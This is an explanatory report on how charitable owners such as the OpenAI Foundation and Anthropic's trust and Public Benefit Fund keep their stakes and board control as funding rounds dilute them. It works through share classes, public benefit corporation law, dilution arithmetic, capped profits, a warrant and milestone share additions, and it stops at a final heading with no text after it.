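# Keeping a charitable owner's stake and influence in an AI company as its value grows

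## What a charitable owner holds, and what it can lose

A charitable owner is a nonprofit, foundation, trust or fund that holds shares in a company for a public purpose rather than private gain. Two of the largest AI companies have such owners. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still owns part of the business and appoints its directors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects most of its board and, since October 2026, a separate fund that holds some of its shares for public benefit. Investors have put sums into both companies that few charities could match, and they receive shares, and sometimes special rights, in return. A charitable owner that does nothing can therefore expect its share of the company to shrink with each round of investment, and it may also lose some influence. A lock is any legal term meant to prevent these losses.

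### Shares, boards and charters

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it usually comes with economic rights and control rights. Economic rights are the claim on dividends, the proceeds if someone buys the company, and the rest of its value. Control rights are the power to vote, elect or remove directors, or block decisions. The directors form the board, which picks the chief executive and oversees management. In a 2023 account of its governance, Anthropic pointed out that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong to stockholders alone. Customers, workers and the general public have none of these rights, so a charity that wants a lasting say over a company does best to hold a share in it.

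The charter is the company's founding document. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, it is formally called the certificate of incorporation. It sets out the classes of shares and the rights of each class, and the directors need stockholder approval for most changes to it. A charter can create any number of classes, so its drafters can give economic rights to one group of stockholders and control rights to another.

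Suppose a bakery has 100 ordinary shares and one special share. Investors own the ordinary shares, which entitle them to all the profits and let them elect two of the five directors. A food charity owns the special share, which lets it elect the other three directors but entitles it to no profits. If the bakery is sold for $10 million, the investors receive all of it. Until then, the charity's directors can outvote the other two on whether to sell, whom to hire as manager and what to do with unsold bread. The charity's control gap is the difference between its 60% of the board seats and its 0% of the value. If the charity instead held 30 of the ordinary shares, without votes, and the special share were cancelled, it would receive $3 million from the sale but have no say in whether to sell.

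Real companies divide economic and voting rights more finely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of stock in Anthropic's filing to go public, three of them with no economic rights. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering in November 2026, all of it in shares with economic rights but no vote on general matters.

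### Who the holder can be, and who can enforce its purpose

The most familiar charitable owner is a nonprofit corporation, which has directors but no stockholders who could sue if those directors strayed from its purpose. In the United States, enforcing that purpose is mainly the state attorney general's job, and members of the public who think a charity has strayed can usually do little more than write to that office. The attorney general's oversight can influence what a charity does. OpenAI's nonprofit spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured the business in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, acknowledged that the company had made several changes as a result.

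A private foundation is a charity funded by one or a few sources, typically a family or a company. The attorney general oversees it too, and federal tax law adds stricter rules, including limits on how much of a single business it may own. OpenAI's nonprofit now calls itself the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not a private foundation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

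Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its founders have to name someone else to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describes how it can be enforced by the company itself or by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. This arrangement works well if trustees neglect the company's interests, but it is a weaker safeguard if they become too deferential to the company, because the company and its stockholders may be content with that.

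The last type is a limited liability company (LLC) owned by the business whose shares it holds. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund in this form. The company preferred it to a 501(c)(3), the usual tax-exempt charity under US law, because it wanted to mix different kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported a week later that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. By default, an LLC's owner, here Anthropic, directs it. Unless the fund's final terms give an outsider some right over it, the people best placed to object to its conduct are Anthropic's stockholders, who are more likely to complain that it gives away too much than too little. The shares, or the money from selling them, also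 stay within Anthropic's corporate group until the fund passes them to someone else.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021) requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Because the definition doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, directors have a lot of discretion, and the PBC label can suggest more protection than it gives.

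Outsiders also have very little power to hold a PBC to its public benefit. A PBC must report on that benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. The Delaware Code allows a charter to require publication or outside certification, but does not itself require either. Only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* sets the threshold at 2% of the company's shares or, for a company on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Stockholders may combine their holdings to reach it.

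For OpenAI, which has no stock exchange listing, 2% comes to about $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026. For Anthropic, now a listed company, $2 million buys roughly 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83, which a mid-sized charity could afford. But the charity would be suing as an investor, and its charitable status would not help its case. The OpenAI Foundation's large stake easily meets the threshold. On a plain reading, Anthropic's trust does not qualify, because it holds a single share with no economic value. Its remedy for a bad decision is to replace the directors who made it. In 2023, Anthropic gave the weakness of the PBC form as its reason for creating the trust. It wrote that the form permits directors to weigh the public's interests without making them answerable to the public.

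### Why the owner's position comes under pressure

Frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, need more money than almost any private business before them. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and a reported $11 billion more in November, and it had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public and had $131 billion of it on hand. Anthropic (2026) still announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares to the public, and Zinner put the company's net proceeds, including a private sale to seven technology companies, at about $117 billion. It needed more money because it had commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of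 it for computing and infrastructure.

A company that raises money this way issues new shares, and any owner who does not buy some of them is diluted, meaning they end up with a lower percentage of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, so it could not have bought enough shares in a $122 billion round to keep its percentage. Even now its wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, which it would have to sell to buy more.

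Investors of this size also ask for terms. When Anthropic created the trust's shares in 2023, it also created a board seat for its newer investors. The trust's designers let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues described as a failsafe for stockholders' interests. Other terms are unrelated to shares. Suppliers who are also investors have contracts with Anthropic that set when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. A charitable owner's votes do not cancel those contracts, though Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used them to pressure the company.

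### Keeping the money and keeping a say

People who want to protect a charitable owner may be trying to ensure that a good part of the company's wealth goes to charity, or that someone with a public purpose can influence what the company does. A charity can succeed completely at the first and fail at the second, like the bakery's charity with its 30 voteless shares.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has both a stake in the company and influence over it. The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and recapitalized it, reorganizing who owned what kind of share, on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. Special rights allow the Foundation to appoint every director of the business and replace them at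 any time, whatever the size of its stake. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, says that others can also remove directors, though only the nonprofit can appoint them.

Anthropic separated voting power from economic rights. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors, but has no economic rights. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company. The founders hold a separate special share that decides the other three seats, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

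The two designs rest on different ideas about incentives. OpenAI argues that a large stake ties the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term success. But the stake also means that the Foundation can lose money when the company is cautious. It held $140.2 billion of equity at the end of 2025, so a safety decision that took 1% off the share price would have reduced the money available for future grants by about $1.4 billion. For this reason, Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial interest. Its trustees lose no money by being cautious, but they have no endowment to pay for their own experts, and they depend on the company for information that it may withhold on certain grounds, such as customer confidentiality. It is unclear which is the greater handicap.

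### Four strengths of lock

How much a promise to a charitable owner is worth depends on which document contains it. Rights in a company's charter are the hardest to undo. One example is the power of Anthropic's trust to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, under the charter in force just before the company went public, turning the trust's share into an ordinary one would require the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other stockholders. That charter had no clause letting stockholders override the trust, but Anthropic had said in 2023 that such an override existed, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Even a charter right can therefore depend on a document that is not public.

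The OpenAI Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company cannot cancel this contract on its own, but the two parties can generally amend it by agreement, and third parties can seldom enforce it. The Foundation appoints the company's board, so the company is unlikely to force a change on it, but the attorneys general would be the main outside check if both sides wanted to weaken the warrant.

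A board policy is weaker, because the directors who adopted it can drop it by an ordinary vote. Anthropic plans to add 2% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but "at the board's discretion", so the board could skip an addition without breaking a promise. The plan's only support comes indirectly from the charter, since the trust elects most of the directors who will decide.

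The largest sum that anyone has promised to charity from Anthropic's shares was promised through personal pledges, which are the least binding kind of commitment. Each of the company's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A court may sometimes enforce a pledge that a charity has relied on, but if the donor has named no recipient, no charity can bring the case. By Lichtenberg's figures, the co-founders own about 240 million shares each. If the pledges cover all of those shares, they come to about 1.34 billion shares, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, compared with about $70 billion in the Public Benefit Fund.

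## How new investment shrinks a fixed stake

The simplest stake a charitable owner can hold is a fixed number of ordinary shares. OpenAI describes its Foundation's 26% stake this way, saying that every equity holder, including the Foundation, owns the same type of traditional stock. After a funding round, such an owner has the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller part of the total.

### The arithmetic of a funding round

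Suppose a company has 100 million shares and a charity owns 20 million of them, or 20%. The company sells 25 million new shares, which brings the total to 125 million. The new investors now hold 20% of the company, so each existing owner's percentage falls by a fifth. The charity still has 20 million shares, but they are now 16% of the company.

In general, a charity that owns a fraction f of a company keeps f(1 − d) after a round that sells a fraction d of the enlarged company. Each later round multiplies the result again. After n rounds that sell d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, the charity's stake is

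f × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

The reductions multiply, so the order of the rounds makes no difference and the total reduction is smaller than the sum. Five rounds of 15% leave an owner with 44% of its original percentage, whereas subtracting 15% five times would leave 25%. For a real round, d is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation, which is the value put on the company just after the round, including the new money. An investor who puts in $30 million at a post-money valuation of $200 million gets 15%.

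Suppose a charity pays $10 million for 20% of a young company, a price that values the whole company at $50 million. The company then raises five rounds of investment, selling a 15% stake in each.

| Round | Post-money valuation | New money | Charity's stake if it buys nothing | Value of that stake | Cost of staying at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $30 million | 17.0% | $34 million | $6 million |
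| 2 | $1 billion | $150 million | 14.5% | $145 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $5 billion | $750 million | 12.3% | $614 million | $150 million |
| 4 | $25 billion | $3.75 billion | 10.4% | $2.6 billion | $750 million |
| 5 | $100 billion | $15 billion | 8.9% | $8.9 billion | $3 billion |

The charity ends with about 8.9% of the company, worth about $8.9 billion. To stay at 20%, it would have had to buy 20% of the new shares in every round, at a total cost of about $3.9 billion, nearly 400 times its original investment.

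Dilution at a fair price costs an owner no money when the new shares are sold. Just before the first round, the company was worth $170 million and the charity's 20% was worth $34 million. Just after it, the company was worth $200 million because it had $30 million more in the bank, and the charity's 17% was still worth $34 million. The charity gives up part of the company's later growth, along with any votes that depend on its percentage. If it exists to make grants, it should care mostly about the dollars, and in this example it has done extremely well. But if its founders meant the public to receive a set proportion of the company's value, it has lost more than half of that proportion.

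Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also shrank. Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* quotes a joint statement that put the stake at roughly 27% after the October 2025 recapitalization. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, it would have been about 32.5%, according to American Bazaar, so OpenAI had sold about 17% of the company in those rounds. The smaller stake was worth about $135 billion, compared with the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed. Microsoft recorded an accounting gain from the dilution because OpenAI's value had risen faster than Microsoft's percentage had fallen.

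Shares issued to staff for work rather than cash also dilute an owner. If the company in the example also issued 2% of itself to employees every year for ten years, the charity would end with about 7.3% instead of 8.9%. Careful investors therefore quote stakes on a fully diluted basis, which counts every option, warrant and convertible note as if it had already become shares. A charity that negotiates for "20%" without saying whether that is fully diluted may have agreed to much less.

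### Three ways to protect a percentage

A pro-rata right lets an existing owner buy enough of each new round to keep its percentage. An owner with 20% may buy 20% of the new shares, at the same price as everyone else. Early investors often receive this right, and it typically ends when the company goes public, after which anyone with the money can buy shares on the market. The right preserves an owner's percentage only if the owner has the cash to use it. Selling old shares to pay for new ones doesn't help, because at the same price the owner ends up with as many shares as it started with.

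Judging by the table, a charity with limited funds could best use such a right in the early rounds. Three quarters of the $3.9 billion falls due in the last round, when the company is worth $100 billion. If the charity bought its full portion of only the first three rounds, it would spend $186 million and finish with 14.5% of the company instead of 8.9%, a difference worth about $5.6 billion. But nobody knows at the third round whether there will be a fifth. Most young companies never get that far, and trustees who put $186 million of charitable money into one that failed would have to justify the decision.

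Price-based anti-dilution terms sound as if they would solve the problem, but they address a different one. They apply only when a company sells new shares for less than an earlier investor paid. That investor normally holds preferred shares, which convert into ordinary shares at a stated price, and the term lowers the conversion price so that each preferred share becomes more than one ordinary share. The usual version is a weighted average:

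new conversion price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the round, B is the number the new investors would have bought for the same money at the old price, and C is the number they actually bought.

If a charity holds 20 million of a company's 100 million shares, bought at 50 cents each, and the company raises $5 million at 25 cents a share, the new investors get 20 million shares instead of the 10 million they would have got at the old price. Under a weighted-average anti-dilution term, the charity's conversion price falls from 50 cents to about 46. Its holding then converts into 21.8 million shares, or 17.9% of the company, compared with 16.7% without the term. A harsher version, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to 25 cents. The charity's holding would double to 40 million shares, or 28.6% of the company, reducing every other shareholder's percentage.

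In the five-round example, neither version would ever take effect, because every round sells shares at more than three times the previous price. This protection helps a charity if the company does badly, but does almost nothing to preserve the charity's position if the company does extremely well.

The third remedy is a stake that cannot be diluted. Whenever the company issues shares to others, it also gives the charity enough free shares to restore its original percentage, f. The new investors still want the full fraction d that they are paying for, so the free shares dilute only the other existing owners. After a round, those owners keep 1 − f − d of the company instead of (1 − f)(1 − d). The difference is f times d, which in the example is 20% of 15%, or 3% of the company in each round.

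Under this lock, the founders, staff and earlier investors bear all the dilution from each round, including the part the charity would normally bear. The charity in effect has a pro-rata right that other people pay for. Their cost is the amount in the table's last column, which is what the charity would have paid to keep its percentage by buying shares. In the fifth round, that is 3% of a $100 billion company, or $3 billion.

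Over the five rounds, the charity's free shares would leave the original founders and staff with about 28% of the company instead of 35%. An early engineer would end with shares worth $35 million instead of $44 million. The company could grant its staff more stock to make up the difference, but each grant would trigger more free shares for the charity, again at the other owners' expense. People who joined or invested early would anticipate this and ask for a larger stake or a lower price at the start.

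The larger the protected stake, the more each round dilutes the other existing owners. With 20% protected, they keep about 81% of their percentage in a round that sells 15% of the company, compared with 85% if there were no lock. With 50% protected, they keep only 70%, and after five such rounds they would have 17% of their original percentage. Few founders or employees would accept that in a company that expects to raise money often.

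The charity in the example also has little reason to object to a bad price, because it gains 20 cents from every dollar the company raises, whatever the new shares sell for. This matters most if the charity also appoints the directors who approve the sale. Other stockholders could reasonably ask for a say over new issues, or for a sunset, a clause that ends a special right at a set date or event. Some universities that take shares in companies founded on their research accept a sunset that ends their protection once the company has raised an agreed sum. This protects the university in early rounds, when shares are cheap, but not in later ones, when they are expensive. That is probably the most an owner without cash can expect to negotiate. Anthropic takes a different approach to the same problem, planning to add shares to its fund as the company's value grows.

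### Votes that shrink and votes that do not

If every share has one vote, an owner's voting power falls at the same rate as its economic stake. A common defense is to give some holders more votes per share. Suppose a charity owns a fraction s of the shares and has k votes for each, while all other shares carry one vote each. The charity has a majority only while ks is greater than 1 − s, so it must own more than 1/(k + 1) of the shares. With ten votes per share, a common ratio, the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

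With ten votes per share, the charity in the worked example would start with 71% of the votes from its 20% stake and still have 54% after the fourth round. The fifth round would take its stake down to 8.9%, just under the threshold for a majority, and its votes down to 49%. With twenty votes per share, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the charity would keep its majority for another three rounds of the same size. Extra votes per share therefore delay the loss of control but don't prevent it. They also give the charity a reason not to sell. Such shares commonly become ordinary shares when transferred, and each sale to pay for grants would bring the charity closer to the threshold.

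A company can avoid diluting existing holders' votes by selling non-voting shares. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it raised $26 billion in a private sale alongside its public offering. According to Zinner, all seven technology companies that took part, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, received non-voting shares. The sale reduced existing holders' economic stakes but not their share of the vote. This approach works only while investors want the shares enough to accept having no vote.

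The other approach is to stop tying votes to the number of shares. A charter can fix a holder's votes as a percentage of the total, as Anthropic's does for its founders, who have 50.1% of the general vote. Or it can attach board seats to a class of shares, so that the one share in the class elects the same number of directors however many other shares the company issues. New voting shares reduce the voting power of the other ordinary holders but don't dilute either of these rights.

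Fixed voting rights cost the company less than a protected economic stake, because the company gives away no extra shares. But as the owner's economic stake shrinks and its votes stay fixed, the control gap widens, and the investors who supply most of the money have more reason to demand a change in the terms before investing more.

### The OpenAI Foundation's percentage

The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI when the recapitalization closed in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the company completed a $122 billion round five months later at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI sold 14.3% of the company in that round, close to the 15% in the worked example. Multiplying the Foundation's 26% by 0.857 gives a stake of about 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

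OpenAI's own figures provide a rough check. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the first $110 billion of the round in February, put the company's value before the new money at $730 billion and the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion". Had the Foundation kept its 26%, its stake would have been worth $218 billion, which the company is unlikely to have described as "over $180 billion". A stake of $180 billion to $190 billion is 21.1% to 22.3% of $852 billion. The upper end matches the formula, and anything lower would probably reflect shares issued to staff since October.

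A large part of the dilution may not have happened yet. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law. If OpenAI isn't issuing shares for that $35 billion until one of those happens, the Foundation held about 23.2% after the March round, and its stake will fall by roughly another percentage point when Amazon pays.

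The November 2026 round made little difference. Deutscher reported that it raised $11 billion, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a later CNBC report of $15 billion. Even the larger sum is only 1.2% of the company's value, and it brings the estimate of the Foundation's stake to about 22.0%. Allowing for staff shares, the estimate is between 21% and 22%. It is closer to 23% if Amazon's conditional shares have not yet been issued. These figures assume that the Foundation has neither bought nor sold stock, and they exclude its warrant.

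In a little over a year, the Foundation's share has fallen by about four percentage points, while the value of its stake has risen from about $130 billion to about $275 billion. At the November valuation, those four points are worth about $50 billion. To keep them, the Foundation would have had to buy 26% of both rounds, for about $36 billion. If the stake had been protected from dilution instead, Microsoft, the employees and the other existing investors would have had reason to resist, because they would have given up an extra 3.7% of the company, worth nearly $32 billion, in the March round alone.

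The Foundation still appoints every director, so its control gap grew from 74 percentage points to about 78.

### Influence bought with a fixed sum

Two funders concerned about the risks of AI put money into these companies early, when tens of millions of dollars was still a significant sum for them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, not the money.

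OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had no shares to sell, so the grant bought no economic stake. It also bought no lasting right to a board seat, which a class of shares can carry. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year, voted with three other directors to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and left when Altman returned. It is hard to judge from outside how much difference the seat made before then. Karnofsky was a director in 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary that later needed so much capital. By March 2026 the company was raising about four thousand times the grant in a single round.

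Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI safety, bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, when he led its first funding round. That round raised $124 million from several investors. Many later rounds have diluted any stake from that time. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, lists two from 2026: $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion in February, and $65 billion at $965 billion in May. Anthropic sold 7.9% of the company in the first and 6.7% in the second, although the second raised more than twice as much. Together they reduced every older percentage stake by about a seventh.

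Selling early can cost an owner far more than dilution. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in its first years, and after FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% for a reported $884 million in 2024, according to Smalera. If the estate had kept the stake, dilution would have had to reduce it to less than 0.1% of the company for it to be worth so little at the May 2026 valuation.

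An early investor who kept their Anthropic stock has therefore probably made a great deal of money, which a donor could now give away. But Anthropic's trust and its founders now choose all seven directors between them, so Tallinn could not elect one even if he had kept every share he bought in 2021.

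## Claims that grow when the company's value grows

A fixed stake gives a charity the same fraction of the company, less dilution, whether the company is worth $1 billion or $10 trillion. Some people who expect AI to transform the economy think the fraction should rise with the company's value. A company whose systems could do most human work might earn more than any business in history, and its owners would get nearly all of the profit. A charity could instead hold a claim that pays little or nothing if the company is merely successful, but a larger share of the gains if they are very large. Such a claim costs investors least in the outcomes they are planning for, so founders may find it easier to negotiate than a large initial stake. OpenAI has used two designs of this kind, and Anthropic adopted another in October 2026.

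### OpenAI's capped profit

When OpenAI's nonprofit created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited what investors and employees could earn. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above these caps belonged to the nonprofit.

Suppose investors put $10 billion into such a company, and their returns are capped at ten times that amount. They receive the first $100 billion that the company distributes, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

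| Total distributed | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

If investors put in I, their returns are capped at m times that amount, and the company distributes V in total, the nonprofit receives V − mI, or nothing if V is less than mI. A fixed stake of f pays fV. The two are equal when V = mI ÷ (1 − f). With mI at $100 billion and f at 26%, that is $100 billion ÷ 0.74, or about $135 billion. Below that total, the 26% stake pays more. These totals are cash paid out over the company's life, not valuations, and a company can be valued at hundreds of billions of dollars for years before it pays a dividend.

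The cap can also give the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer risk, even though its purpose includes safety. For example, the company might have to choose between a safe plan that will distribute $100 billion and a gamble with an even chance of distributing $180 billion or nothing. The gamble is worse on average, and a nonprofit with a 26% stake would expect $23.4 billion from it, compared with $26 billion from the safe plan. Under the cap, the nonprofit would get nothing from the safe plan and an average of $40 billion from the gamble.

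Investors have a much better incentive when total distributions are far above the cap. If a safety delay reduced distributions from $1 trillion to $900 billion, the nonprofit would lose $100 billion, and the investors would still get their full $100 billion, though perhaps later. If the nonprofit instead held a 26% stake, it would lose only $26 billion, but the other owners would lose $74 billion and have a strong reason to oppose the delay.

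Even with a cap on investors' returns, later investment can reduce what a nonprofit receives. It does not change the nonprofit's percentage, but it raises the total that the company must distribute before the nonprofit gets anything. If the company in the example later raised $50 billion with a cap of five times, the new investors could claim $250 billion. The nonprofit would then receive nothing until distributions passed $350 billion, and its part of $1 trillion in distributions would fall from $900 billion to $650 billion.

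Fortune reported in early 2023 that OpenAI's investors could receive about $255 billion before the equity reverted to the nonprofit: Microsoft's $13 billion investment, $92 billion of profit for Microsoft and $150 billion for other investors. In 2026 OpenAI raised up to $137 billion more. If those investors had accepted a cap as low as five times their money, up to another $685 billion of claims would have come ahead of the nonprofit's.

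A fixed multiple is also a poor measure of an investor's return, because it ignores time. A tenfold return equals 58% a year if it arrives after five years, but only 12% a year if it takes twenty. According to press reports from 2023, OpenAI changed its terms so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. That would have reassured patient investors but reduced the nonprofit's share. A tenfold cap that grows at that rate reaches about 62 times after ten years. In the example, the investors could then take $619 billion of a $1 trillion total, leaving the nonprofit $381 billion. After thirteen years the cap would exceed $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing.

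OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in October 2025, after investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring.

### The OpenAI Foundation's warrant

The warrant that the OpenAI Foundation received in the same recapitalization restores a little of the old design. It gives the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which is late October 2040 counting from October 28, 2025.

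The Foundation's original 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. If the share price rose tenfold, all the shares that existed at that valuation would be worth $5 trillion. OpenAI has since issued enough new shares to increase the total by about 18%, so the company would have to be worth about $5.9 trillion, and more if it keeps issuing shares. A tenfold rise over 15 years is 16.6% a year. At the valuation reported in November 2026, the share price had already slightly more than doubled, so it would need to grow by about 12% a year for the rest of the 15 years to complete the tenfold rise.

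OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers or the price, if any, that the Foundation would pay for them. It has said only that the extra equity would be significant, and that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. The phrase "after 15 years" is ambiguous. If it means the price on a single date in 2040, the Foundation would get no shares from the warrant if the price rose twentyfold by 2035 but lost most of that gain by 2040. If it means any time from 2040 onward, the Foundation could wait for the price to rise again.

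In its tax filing, the Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes the total as equity and warrants, so the $26.8 billion is almost certainly the value of the warrant.

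A conditional right to receive a share later cannot be worth more than the share is today, unless the right also brings dividends in the meantime. The warrant must therefore cover shares that were worth at least $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. That is 19% of the value of the Foundation's equity, or about 5% of the company. If the share price reaches ten times its 2025 level, those shares will be worth at least $250 billion.

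The true number is probably higher, because the Foundation may never receive the shares. Standard option pricing gives the value today of a right to one free share at a future date, if the price is then above a target K, as

S × Φ(d), where d = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)

S is today's price, r is the interest rate, T is the number of years to wait, σ is the share's volatility (how much its price typically moves in a year), and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns d into a fraction between 0 and 1. With an interest rate of 4.5% and volatility of 50%, the right is worth about 56% of a share, so $26.8 billion would imply a warrant over roughly 9% of the company. The warrant would cover about 6% of the company if volatility were 70%, and about 23% if it were 30%, which seems too low for a young AI company. These estimates assume that the Foundation pays nothing for the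 shares.

By the same method, the warrant would have been worth around $60 billion at the November 2026 valuation. The Foundation can't spend any of that. Its equity stake is worth far more, about $275 billion.

The warrant grants all of the Foundation's extra shares at a single price threshold, whereas the Foundation's claim under the capped profit grew gradually. At 9.9 times the starting price, the Foundation receives no extra shares, and at 10.1 times it receives all of them. Near the date, a small change in the price could determine who gets hundreds of billions of dollars. The Foundation's directors would have a reason to favor anything that pushed the price above the threshold, while other stockholders would gain if it stayed just below. A series of smaller thresholds would weaken both incentives, and Anthropic chose that approach for its fund.

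### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on October 18, 2026, subject to stockholder approval. Its filing to go public, eight days later, described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote, as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus, gives the holding as 846,840,960 shares of Anthropic Class N, which has no general vote. Those shares were 5% of the fully diluted total on June 30 and were worth about $70.3 billion at the offering price of $83 a share.

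The fund's percentage has already fallen. The public offering added 1.127 billion shares. If the seven technology companies in the private sale also paid $83 a share, their $26 billion bought about 313 million more, and the fund's 5% became about 4.6%. Without additions, that percentage will keep shrinking, as it would for any other fixed stake.

The directors may add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the share price passes a milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, 50% above the offering price, and each later one is 50% above the one before. The October announcement tied the additions to the company's value, but the prospectus ties them to the share price. That condition is harder to meet, because a company can raise its total value by selling new shares without making the old ones worth more.

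The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, a period of almost six months. The average closing price over the ten trading days before the addition must also be above it. The shares closed at $87.64 on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), so they would have to rise 42% and stay there for more than four months, and the board could not make the first addition before the spring of 2027. The test stops the company from giving away shares after a brief spike, but a boom that lasted half a year could still trigger an addition just before a crash.

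| Milestone | Share price | Multiple of offering price | Fund's maximum before dilution | Fund's maximum after dilution by the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | 1.0 | 5% | 4.6% |
| 1 | $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 2 | $186.75 | 2.3 | 9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | $280.13 | 3.4 | 11% | 10.1% |
| 4 | $420.19 | 5.1 | 13% | 11.9% |
| 5 | $630.28 | 7.6 | 15% | 13.6% |

A tenfold rise, to $830, passes five milestones but not the sixth, at $945.42, so the fund could have at most about 15% of the company before dilution. The last column starts from the 4.6% that remained after the offering. It also accounts for the larger total after each addition, since new shares equal to 2% of the old total are only 1.96% of the new one. Sales of shares to investors and grants to staff would lower these figures further.

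If the board made every permitted addition and the price reached $830, the fund would hold about 2.8 billion shares worth $2.3 trillion. The original shares alone would be worth about $700 billion, so the additions could more than triple the value of the public's stake.

But they do much less than a cap would. Each milestone requires a larger rise in dollars than the last but adds the same 2%. The fund would need thirteen additions to reach 26%, the OpenAI Foundation's original stake, and the share price would have to rise to almost 200 times the offering price. At that price, Anthropic would be worth about $380 trillion, counting the new shares, which is more than three times the world's current annual output.

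### Profits or share price as the trigger

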